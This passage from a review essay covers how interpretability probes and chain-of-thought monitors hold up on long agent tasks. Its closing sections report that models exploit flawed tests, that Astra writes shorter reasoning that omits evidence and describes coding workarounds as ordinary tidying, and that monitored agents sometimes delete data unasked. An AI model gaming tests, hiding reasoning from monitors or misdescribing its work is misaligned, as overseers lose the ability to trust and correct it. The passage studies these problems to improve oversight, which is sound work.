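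The paper tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples of a character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, answering questions. On steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, and the correlation was the same for a 70-billion-weight Llama. That is high for a formula with only four adjustable numbers. However, the formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, and it breaks down under very strong steering, when behaviour drifts towards chance.

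The formula can't account for the steering reversal in the chakras conversation. Since a is a constant, steering towards a concept may lose its visible effect but can never push the model the other way. An exploratory test in the same paper also suggests that directions change with the context. When the researchers recomputed the steering vector with examples already in the context, it was much less similar to the original after a single example. A more general rule would have to allow for this change.

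Ordinary text creates another difficulty because it isn't a list of matching examples. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Different models had disagreed on the safety questions, so these were not settled opinions. Models also changed their answers after reading, even when nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to survey questions after reading long political texts, but only 10.8% after doing its own research online.

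The pace of these shifts depended on the model, the text and what the researchers measured. Stated opinions moved in the first few rounds of persuasion, while the actions models chose kept changing as the conversation went on. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with two conservative texts, but most of the shift came early with two progressive ones. To predict these shifts from the formula, a monitor would need to know how heavily each model weighs each passage as evidence. Geng and colleagues measured only answers and actions, so it's also unknown whether any internal direction reversed.

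It may be easier to read the model's current state than to predict it from the text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) did this for emotions in stories. After every sentence, they asked a model how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. They trained probes to predict those ratings from the activations at the end of the sentence, before the model saw the question. The probes predicted the ratings well on new stories, and the ratings traced smooth paths through a low-dimensional space. Steering towards happiness moved the path towards the happy region. The probes kept working as the context changed, at least over the length of a story.

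This result only partly supports the optimistic view. Bigelow and colleagues trained their probes to match the model's own ratings, which is the right target for learning how the model judges a story. In the chakras conversation, a truth probe trained the same way would accurately show that the model now treats false claims as true. An overseer who doesn't know the subject couldn't tell whether the claims were true or the model only treated them as true.

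Training the probe on a wider range of contexts should help, but one addition may achieve little. The one in the opposite-day experiment made the probe work on opposite day but left it just as likely to fail in the longer conversations. Another safeguard would be to insert questions with known answers from time to time and check that the probe still classifies them correctly. These questions would have to be about the topic under discussion, because the direction kept working on general facts while it reversed on that topic. Someone would also have to know the answers, which is easy for chakras but not for the questions where people most want a truth probe, the ones they can't answer themselves.

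## Do interpretability tools built on short inputs work on long tasks?

A probe can fail on a long input even if the model represents everything as it did on short ones, because the probe has to combine scores from thousands of tokens into one output. Google ran into this problem when it built probes to detect misuse of Gemini. The cause was simple, so the case is a useful comparison for failures that are harder to diagnose.

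### Probes that look for cyberattacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second language model could judge every prompt, but that can double the cost of the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the second model because it uses activations that Gemini already computes. The work has informed the misuse probes that Google now runs for Gemini's users. Requests to attack a system are hard for any such classifier to detect because they can look much like requests to defend one, or like ordinary programming.

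The 3,175 prompts in the training set were short, apart from 41 conversations with several turns. The researchers also used only short prompts to choose the cut-off above which a probe's score counts as a detection. They made long test prompts by joining a short harmful or harmless request to whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, or nearly 2,000 pages.

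### Why averaging fails

The simplest design scores each token separately, then averages the scores:

```
probe score = (1/n) * sum over tokens j of  w·x_j
```

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the activation vector at token j and w is the probe's direction. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the cut-off is 0.

```
200 tokens:       (100*5 - 100) / 200          =   2
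600 tokens:       (100*5 - 500) / 600          =   0
100,000 tokens:   (100*5 - 99,900) / 100,000   =  -0.99
```

The request and its scores stay the same, but beyond 600 tokens the harmless material outweighs them. In the real tests, a probe of this kind missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

An attention probe is more selective because it learns a weight for each token and takes a weighted average, using the same softmax operation as a transformer's attention. But softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so harmless tokens still dilute the score. If every harmful token in the example counted 55 times as much as a harmless one, the score would be 4.9 in the 200-token input and −0.7 in the 100,000-token one. The real attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues write that the probe raises too many alarms on long inputs,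 but in their main results it flagged no harmless long prompts, so dilution explains those results better.

### Taking the highest score instead

One solution is to take the maximum score across tokens. The MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own direction, and adds up each head's highest token score. If a head gives the harmful tokens a score of 5, it contributes 5 no matter how much code surrounds them.

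A probe that flags an input when its highest-scoring token crosses a cut-off is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer input, because more tokens could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million crosses the cut-off, and tokens are independent, a 200-token prompt has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. When the researchers replaced an attention probe's weighted average with a maximum after training, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

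Their preferred design is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest window:

```
window score at t = sum of a_j * v_j / sum of a_j      over the last 10 tokens
probe score       = highest window score over all t
```

In the formula, v_j is a token's score and a_j is its weight. With equal weights, one token scoring 5 among nine scoring −1 gives −0.4, which is below the cut-off, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 5, still give 5. The researchers also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and also found ones that take a maximum.

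| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
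| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked to judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The second row is the most informative for interpretability. Its probe learns a direction by plain averaging on short prompts, as the first row's probe does, but when used it keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and reports the highest value that average reaches. This change cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. A direction learned from short prompts therefore still picks out harmful tokens in prompts of almost a million tokens, and the earlier misses were caused by the averaging rather than by a change in what Gemini represents.

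A single outlier can easily distort the running average, though. After a series of tokens scoring −1, one token scoring 5 raises the average to 2, which is why this probe flagged so many harmless long prompts.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations of such long inputs don't fit in the chips' memory. The better probe designs did almost as well without long training prompts. Kramár and colleagues compare methods by an overall error rate that weighs false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. On this measure, the attention probe trained on long prompts had an error of 2.4%, AlphaEvolve's design 2.5% and the ten-token windows 2.6%.

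Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better when asked to judge the prompts itself, at 2.0%, although several probes beat it under an earlier weighting that penalised missed attacks less. The best results came from sending Flash only the roughly 8% of prompts that the probe was unsure about, but the uncertainty in these figures is large. Flash Lite, a cheaper model, missed more than half of the long attacks even though it read the text rather than the activations, so long inputs are evidently hard for other kinds of classifier too.

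### What the repaired probes still missed

The ten-token-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% and 36%, so the longer training prompts did little to help with either kind of attack. Flash missed 14% and 21%.

Conversations are difficult for any method that looks for a single incriminating passage, because a plan spread over many turns may not contain one. The running-average probe missed only 5% of the gradual attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations that the researchers had written to resemble the attacks.

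An agent's work over several hours is more like those conversations than like a short request attached to a lot of code. The Gemini probes also read only the model's input, and the researchers did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a task. Their results show how to handle long inputs, but not whether a probe keeps working as an agent acts, sees the results and builds up a history.

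### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal and colleagues studied a system that does act, the web-browsing agent mentioned earlier. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to take up to ten actions per task on live websites. At each step the prompt described the page, repeated up to three previous steps and listed every available action, and the model had to choose from that list. Across 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. In one episode, the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. The list included a link marked "Shop", but the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list.

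The researchers saw part of what went wrong using the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words by passing them through the model's output stage early. In the later layers, the invented actions converged on general words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24 the model often produced the Chinese word for "search" before settling on the English one. It seems to have chosen a general kind of action and named a button to match, whether or not the page had one.

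As described earlier, a probe could predict many of the invented actions before the model wrote anything, and steering could correct most of them. The probes did better, and steering worked best, once the model began to name the page element. Steering corrected 85% of the invented actions at one strength, but at double that strength it corrected none and spoiled 97% of the valid ones. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the probes gave the earliest warning, corrected at most 42% of the invented actions.

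### Assumptions that failed

Explaining the errors proved much harder. Aghzal and colleagues argue that the standard methods depend on conditions that agents don't meet.

Circuit tracing works best when a few components account for most of a behavior. In studies of grammar, for example, researchers can compare "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The key to the cabinet is" and find the attention heads that respond to the difference. The researchers studying the web agent disturbed one component at a time, amplifying a layer's MLP tenfold or adding noise to an attention head. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but those actions were mostly garbled strings of code, unlike the plausible search boxes that the agent normally invented.

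Adjusting several components together helped only a little. The best combination strengthened every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

The relevant part of the input was no easier to isolate. Damaging the activations over the list of actions lowered the probability of "Search" far more than damaging those over the task description. But this doesn't explain why the list led the model to invent a button. The list also wasn't always necessary, because in half of the valid steps the record of past actions contained the element too.

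To find which activations cause a decision, researchers often use activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. The two runs should differ in just one respect, so that the copy's effect is easy to interpret. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs just 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on different pages. Researchers can still compare the runs at the moment of the deletion, but any later comparison mixes the effect of the deletion with the effects of a different page and history.

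The probe could already detect the coming error at the end of the prompt, so an analysis of only the token where the false name appears would start too late. The researchers suspect that some of the commitment to the error builds up over earlier steps, but they didn't trace it back that far.

These failures appeared in tasks of at most ten actions, with three previous steps in the prompt, so acting in a changing environment was enough to cause them, even without a long task. The study covers one small model and one kind of mistake. It reports probe scores for all steps together, so it doesn't show whether the probes got worse as a task went on.

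### A new format for the same list

The reformatted action list mentioned earlier provides the most direct evidence about harnesses. The original prompt listed the actions in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Aghzal and colleagues replaced this with a numbered list and an instruction to answer in the new style, but kept the tasks and the codes that identify page elements the same. They then used the steering vector from the JSON version on the numbered version.

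| Steering strength | Invented actions corrected, JSON | Invented actions corrected, numbered list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 58.1% |

Steering spoiled about the same share of valid actions in both formats. The percentages suggest that the tests used only about 41 invented actions in the first format and 31 in the second, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but steering did worse in the second format at every strength. It still corrected more than half of the errors at the highest of these strengths, so the direction's effect had weakened but not reversed.

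A developer might make a change like this just to tidy up a prompt, and it would make a monitor tuned to the old format less reliable.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction is tied to the format as well as to the error. One possible explanation is a fault in the tool: the probe relied on features of JSON that happened to accompany errors in its training data. Another is that the model represents the upcoming error along a different direction when it reads a numbered list, in which case even a perfect probe for JSON would do poorly. Training a new probe on the numbered lists and comparing its direction with the old one would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers don't report doing this.

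### Following an agent step by step

In another study, *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each step of a task to find out when an agent starts to go wrong. The final result doesn't show this, because a run that ends in failure may have begun well. In one example, an agent in a simulated house has to place a roll of paper next to the toilet. It sensibly goes to the toilet and searches the shelves, but then imagines a drawer that isn't there and never recovers.

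To score a step, the researchers let the agent continue from that point several times and averaged the final rewards:

```
r_t = (1/N) * sum of final rewards over N continuations from step t
```

If four out of five continuations succeeded, the step scored 0.8. They then compared each score with those of steps they already knew to be successful or failing. A step counted as successful only if its score was typical of successful steps and higher than roughly 90% of the failing ones. The rule for failing steps was the reverse, and steps that met neither condition got no label. They then trained probes to distinguish successful from failing steps using the model's activations.

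The probes worked well in ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science experiments. On task types the agent had trained on, they were 83% to 100% accurate. On new task types, they were at least 92% accurate up to step 6, but only 73% to 80% accurate at step 7. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, accuracy fell from 95% at step 2 to 75% at step 10 in all four layers reported.

The apparent decline in probe accuracy as a task goes on seems to rest on very few test cases. All the ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 test cases. ScienceWorld had 360 test tasks of the familiar kind, yet the accuracies of 83% and 92% at step 7 match 10 and 11 correct answers out of 12. If so, most steps got no label, and the probes had to classify only the clearest cases.

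High accuracy at step 2 is also ambiguous. The agent has done almost nothing by then, but its activations already depend on the task description, so the probe may have learned which tasks are hard rather than whether this attempt is going well.

Each step had its own probe, so the experiment shows that information about success remains readable as the history grows, but not that the same direction encodes it at every step. The direction could change from step to step, and each new probe would learn the new one. Using the step-2 probe at step 10 would test for this. Kaur and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for each environment before probing it, so the study does not cover the case of unchanged weights.

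Steering the ScienceWorld agent towards success once, at step 3, raised its accuracy by 1.1%. Sampling several attempts and keeping the best raised it by 2.8%, and further training on preferred behaviour raised it by 6.8%. So a probe that classifies steps well doesn't necessarily give strong control over the agent.

### Features with labels that are too broad

The label on a sparse autoencoder feature comes from a limited set of examples, but people often read it as if it applied to everything the model might encounter.

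*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built from selected autoencoder features with classifiers built from the raw activations of the same model, Gemma 2 9B. Eight of the tasks tested the classifiers on text that differed from the training text, for example in language or in the way names were written. The classifiers built from features often generalized worse to the new text.

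One task was to detect whether a sentence mentions a living room. A single feature, labeled as detecting such mentions, scored 0.99 on English sentences (0.5 is chance) but only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers then gave the model the phrase "living room" in 15 other languages. The feature responded less to all of them than to English, and not at all to French.

The model had not changed; the feature had always responded mainly to the English phrase, so a label like "mentions of living rooms" was too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues considered another explanation, that the classifiers had picked up irrelevant features that happened to fit the training examples. Removing such features improved results by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the three tasks they examined, but the loss from the change in text was much larger.

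Their prompts were at most 1,024 tokens long, so these results concern unfamiliar text, not length. But an agent's context tends to become less familiar as it fills with logs, code, error messages and web pages in other languages. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no suitable features for some of this. Aghzal and colleagues applied one with 131,072 features to their web agent, and the features that best distinguished invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words.

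### Familiar concepts in new combinations

A long context can also combine concepts that rarely occur together in training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that this can make a probe fail even if the model represents each concept exactly as before.

The difficulty arises when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The concepts' directions then overlap. Take three concepts in two dimensions, with invented directions chosen for easy arithmetic:

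```
concept 1 = (1, 0)     concept 2 = (0, 1)     concept 3 = (-1, -1)

training:   1 and 2 together   ->  ( 1,  1)
            2 and 3 together   ->  (-1,  0)
new:        1 and 3 together   ->  ( 0, -1)
```

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for concept 1 on the first two cases. A natural choice is the line halfway between them, which gives the score 2x + y − 0.5 for activations (x, y). The training scores are 2.5 with concept 1 and −2.5 without it, so the probe classifies both cases correctly. In the new case the score is −1.5, so the probe wrongly classifies concept 1 as absent.

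Someone who knows the three directions, and knows that at most two concepts are present in positive amounts, can still work out which concepts are present, because only concepts 1 and 3 add up to (0, −1). This method, called sparse coding, solves a separate problem for each input instead of applying one fixed rule to all of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that to represent a million concepts with 100 active at once, a model needs about 920 dimensions if the concepts are read out with a method of this kind, but about 20,000 if they are read out with only linear probes. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions.

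In experiments on artificial data, sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear probes on the raw activations, and more training data didn't help.

The problem could be in the dictionary of directions an autoencoder learns or in the encoder, which uses the dictionary to decide which features are active. When the researchers replaced the encoder with the puzzle-solving method but kept the dictionary, the results barely improved, which showed that the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions. An older method of learning a dictionary did better with up to 500 concepts, reaching 92% accuracy compared with 83% for linear probes, but it failed when there were thousands.

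The artificial "model" never changes, so these failures come from the tool. It is less certain that the tool fails in the same way on real models. The researchers tested activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and the older method slightly outperformed autoencoders. But those tests used the same kinds of text for training and testing, because no public benchmark holds back particular combinations of concepts in natural language. The theory also assumes that activations are sums of concepts with fixed directions, but the factuality direction that reversed partway through a conversation suggests that this is not always true.

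### Testing one finding in two harnesses

None of the studies discussed so far retests an earlier finding about a model's internals on the same weights with harness features such as retained reasoning, compaction or a searchable log switched on and off. The comparison of the web agent's two list formats comes closest, but list format is a minor feature of a harness. Aghzal and colleagues also point out that no benchmarks exist for testing interpretability methods on agents.

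The comparisons on ARC-AGI-3 show that these features can greatly affect behaviour, which makes the lack of matching internal measurements more serious. An experiment to provide those measurements would need an open model, because researchers have to record its activations. One candidate is Kimi K3, which Fox and colleagues ran on NetHack with and without a log.

Suppose a researcher has a probe that predicts whether the agent's next move will be a mistake. Write A(p, q) for its accuracy when the researcher trains it in harness p and tests it in harness q, with B for a bare harness and F for one with every feature switched on. Two measurements in the full harness would reveal most of what matters:

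| Old probe, A(B, F) | New probe, A(F, F) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The finding carries over |
| Low | High | The information is still there, but the old probe no longer reads it |
| Well below chance | High | The direction has reversed |
| Low | Low | A probe of this kind can't read the information at that point |

The result in the second row could be due to either the tool or the model. To find out which, the researcher would train one more probe on data from both harnesses. If a single direction works in both, the old probe had probably learned something specific to the bare harness. If none does, the model probably represents the upcoming mistake differently in each. In the last row, the information might have moved into a file the model hasn't opened yet.

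The runs would also diverge, as the web agent's did, because an agent with a log makes different moves from one without. To avoid this, the researcher could record a single run and replay it. At every decision, the researcher would present the same history twice, once as the bare harness would show it and once as the full harness would, and record the activations before the model answers. The game and earlier moves would be identical, so any difference in the activations would come from how the harness presents the past. Replaying a run would not show how the agent behaves when it chooses its own moves, so the researcher would also need live runs.

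## When plans and skills are stored outside the model, who can read them?

A probe can't detect what is in a file that the model hasn't opened yet, but a person can open the file. This is a good reason to hope that capability stored outside a model will be easier to oversee than capability in the weights. Whether the person will understand the file depends on what the agent wrote.

### A shorthand for a puzzle

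In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep, so the notes have to contain whatever it will need later. When ARC Prize went through GPT-6 Astra's games, it found that Astra had made up a compact notation for them. These entries come from s5i5, a game in which the player clicks on controls to rotate coloured mechanisms and change their lengths:

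```
L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
```

The numbers attached to the mechanisms are colour codes. The top line gives the game's level, how far a part has turned, and the lengths of the mechanisms. The middle line is Astra's plan to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1. The bottom line lists where the controls are, so "14+=(59,11)" presumably means that clicking on column 59, row 11 lengthens the colour-14 mechanism.

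ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Someone with the game open could work out most of them, for example by clicking on (59,11) and watching what happens. The "q2" is harder. ARC Prize explains it as a local rotation index, but a reader couldn't guess that from the letter and would have to see how Astra used it over several moves. Other entries are close to plain English. In a different game Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

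### Programs for a maze

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness with a searchable log, where it could write and run code. Astra built a new set of tools for each game, and in the more involved runs these grew into small software libraries.

One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with `maze_solver.py`, a program for finding its way around. Astra then added the rules of combat in `combat_solver.py` and modelled the patrols' movements in `patrol_solver.py`. `sync_state.py` checked Astra's predictions against what happened in the game.

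Fox and colleagues describe a similar check by Claude Fable 5 in the game s5i5. The model had written a simulator of the game, and it then wrote a script that replayed the logged moves through the simulator and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. The model used the mismatches to correct a rule it had got wrong. Outside readers can run a script like this on the same log, so they don't have to trust the model's account of the rules.

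### Which part of the skill is in the files?

A finished route-finding program can solve new mazes of the same kind without a language model, so that part of the skill is in the file. The model chose to write such a program and identified that patrols needed separate treatment. On each turn, it also has to choose which program to run and whether to trust the result. The shorthand depends on the model even more, because "extend8 to3" has no effect until someone or something interprets it.

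Deleting the files is one way to find out how much they hold. As described earlier, Fox and colleagues wiped GPT-5.5's working files after every call, and its score hardly changed as long as the complete log remained. The model could evidently rebuild whatever it needed. The files mostly held things it had made, and the ability to make them was in the weights. Without the log, the agent relied far more on its own notes, using 30% of its tool calls to write files, compared with under 5% with the log.

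Another test is to give the files to a different model. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent keeps improving the instructions that another agent follows when preparing context for a task. They moved finished contexts from stronger models to weaker ones and report that performance fell less than with earlier methods. The contexts may have lacked some of the stronger model's skill, but a weaker model would probably do worse with any context, so the drop is hard to interpret. A fairer test would use two equally capable models, only one of which had written the notes. If that model did better with them, the notes would depend on knowledge they don't contain, such as what "q2" means.

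### The case for keeping knowledge in text

Zhou and colleagues explain why knowledge in a model's weights is hard to manage. Changing a single fact, such as who leads a country, takes retraining or a direct edit to the weights, and either can damage something else. Auditing is also hard, because the model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. If the same fact is in a text file, someone can search for it, correct it or delete it. The harness can also log every model call, tool use, and memory read or write. Permissions can go in a file too, where anyone with access can check what the agent was allowed to do.

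Ye and colleagues list interpretability first among the advantages of improving a model's context instead of its weights. They reason that the context is interpretable because it stores experience in natural language.

They are right that text is easier to read and edit than weights. In the opening example, a person reading the agent's notes could have spotted the guess about limited moves and fixed it in seconds. There is no comparably easy way to fix a false belief in the weights.

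But this argument is about the format of the knowledge, and people may still fail to understand what they read. Ye and colleagues' contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, and the longest would fill about 170 pages. They could also include code that selects different passages for different questions. Someone who had read everything in the folder would still have to run that code to find out which passages the model received for a particular question.

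Deletion also gives an overseer less control than it seems to. If the household agent's note about the sink were deleted, the agent would lose that fact, at least until it rediscovered it. But deleting a maze solver might achieve very little, because the model that wrote it can write another.

### Notes that are hard to follow or leave things out

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two properties of a model's written reasoning, *legibility* and *coverage*. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it includes the steps someone would need to reach the same answer. Stored notes can also be hard to follow or leave out necessary steps.

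Astra's shorthand has so far made its notes only slightly harder to read, but it also makes them harder to search. Someone who searched the s5i5 notes for "rotate" would find the entry about the controls but miss "hub q2", which records the rotation itself. Another language model might be able to translate the notes, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* raises the possibility that AI monitors could understand reasoning that people can't. The people in charge would then have to trust a translation they couldn't easily check.

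The amount of material is another obstacle. Reading one of Fox and colleagues' 320,000-line logs at one line per second would take about 89 hours. Most of the lines are rows of game boards. A program can search the lines almost instantly, but only for things someone has thought to look for.

Finding a note also doesn't prove that the agent used it. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a memory system fails to retrieve the right record, the agent behaves as if it had never stored that record. To connect a note with a decision, an overseer needs to know both what was in the store and which records the harness put into the context at that step.

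Compaction mainly damages coverage. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they have a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. Repeated summaries keep the sport because it makes up most of the conversation, but they may drop the remark about gambling. If they do, the chatbot no longer has the reason to refuse when the person later asks for betting tips. An overseer who sees only the latest summary will see an ordinary conversation about sport and an ordinary answer.

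The example is hypothetical, but the problem is general. Fox and colleagues note that it may become clear only much later which details mattered. Waites's remedy is to "pin" important text so that it goes back into the context word for word after every compaction. This protects whatever someone recognised as important at the time. Saving the full conversation before each compaction would preserve the rest for later investigation, even if the model never saw it again.

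Asking the agent what happened is not a reliable substitute. Waites tested his compaction system by setting it to run after a single message, and it replaced a context of 3,404 tokens with a summary of 541. When he asked the agent whether it had been through a compaction, it said no. It described the summary accurately but said it was a briefing that the system provides at the start of a conversation. After Waites added a count of compactions to the context, the agent answered correctly. It had made up a plausible history because it had no record of the real one, so an overseer should get such facts from the harness's logs.

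### Hidden text and state that is not text

ARC Prize could read the least in the runs where Astra performed best, because it can't see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves. OpenAI can read Astra's reasoning, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated monitors that do so. A policy prevents outsiders from reading it, but OpenAI can make exceptions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to the reasoning for two of the three days it spent testing Astra. It had no such access for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 to see how often each model remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

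Changing policy wouldn't make activations readable, because even the developer needs tools such as probes to interpret them. Memory stored outside the model can have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues mention a system called ENGRAM that compresses memories into latent representations, which are numbers rather than text.

Developers could also redesign models so that more of their reasoning stays in numerical form. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so allow more computation before the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until no one could read their models' reasoning. Their alarm did not depend on the design making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and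 now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

### Why written reasoning might be revealing

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working through a problem, before it acts or answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should have automated systems read this text for signs of misbehaviour. They base this argument partly on how transformers work.

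Inside a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when attention carries it between tokens. The only way for a result from the top layer to get back to the bottom is for the model to write a token, which it then reads as new input. This limits how many steps of computation can build on one another:

```
without writing anything:    at most L layers in a row
after writing n tokens:      roughly n * L layers in a row
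```

A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out a chain of about 60,000 layers of computation, compared with 60 if it writes nothing. Korbak and colleagues conclude that for hard enough problems, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. The same reasoning applies to an agent's notes, because a file that the model writes and later reads also carries information from the top layer back to the bottom.

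Their other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Training usually rewards the final answer without grading the steps, so a model has little incentive to make its reasoning look acceptable. Models that were exploiting flaws in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

The argument depends on several conditions. The task has to be hard enough to require written reasoning. The model also has to use words with their usual meanings, which its training on human text encourages but doesn't guarantee. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write it even when it doesn't reflect what the model is doing. Training the answers to please people may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Finally, the architecture must not let the model do long reasoning without writing it down, for example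 by looping activations back through the network many times.

Even if all these conditions hold, the chain of thought may be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. If a harmful task is easy enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe.

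### Astra writes less of its reasoning down

Some of these conditions seem to be weakening with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In some of the tests, OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, but the decline also appeared in tests without that instruction.

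In those ordinary tests, Astra does a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. For instance, the researchers might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. They compare the monitor's judgement with the correct one and calculate a score that amounts to

```
score = (share of real cases caught) * (share of other cases cleared)
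```

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it never clears anything.

OpenAI ran the tests with monitors that saw different parts of the record:

| What the monitor can read, besides the task | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
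| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which often omit the evidence the monitor needs. In terms of the earlier distinction, this is mainly a loss of coverage. OpenAI also attributes part of the improvement in the second row to quirks in the tests rather than to greater openness.

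A few of the differences remained when the researchers compared chains of the same length. In one set of health questions, the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Its final answers, though, mentioned the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write plainly that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. But readable words that understate what the model is doing may be worse for a monitor than obviously coded language, because they give no sign that they need decoding.

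Astra also depends less on written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models could, including some that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to reason in the answer itself. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may take a person about ten times as long as those earlier models could do. Korbak and colleagues had predicted that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more in their activations.

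OpenAI says it released Astra because other tests suggest the model behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But those counts also come from a monitor, so lower monitorability could reduce them even if behaviour stayed the same. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many of the serious cases, such as deleting someone's data without asking, are visible in the model's actions. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought, and it is investigating alternatives such as monitoring activations.

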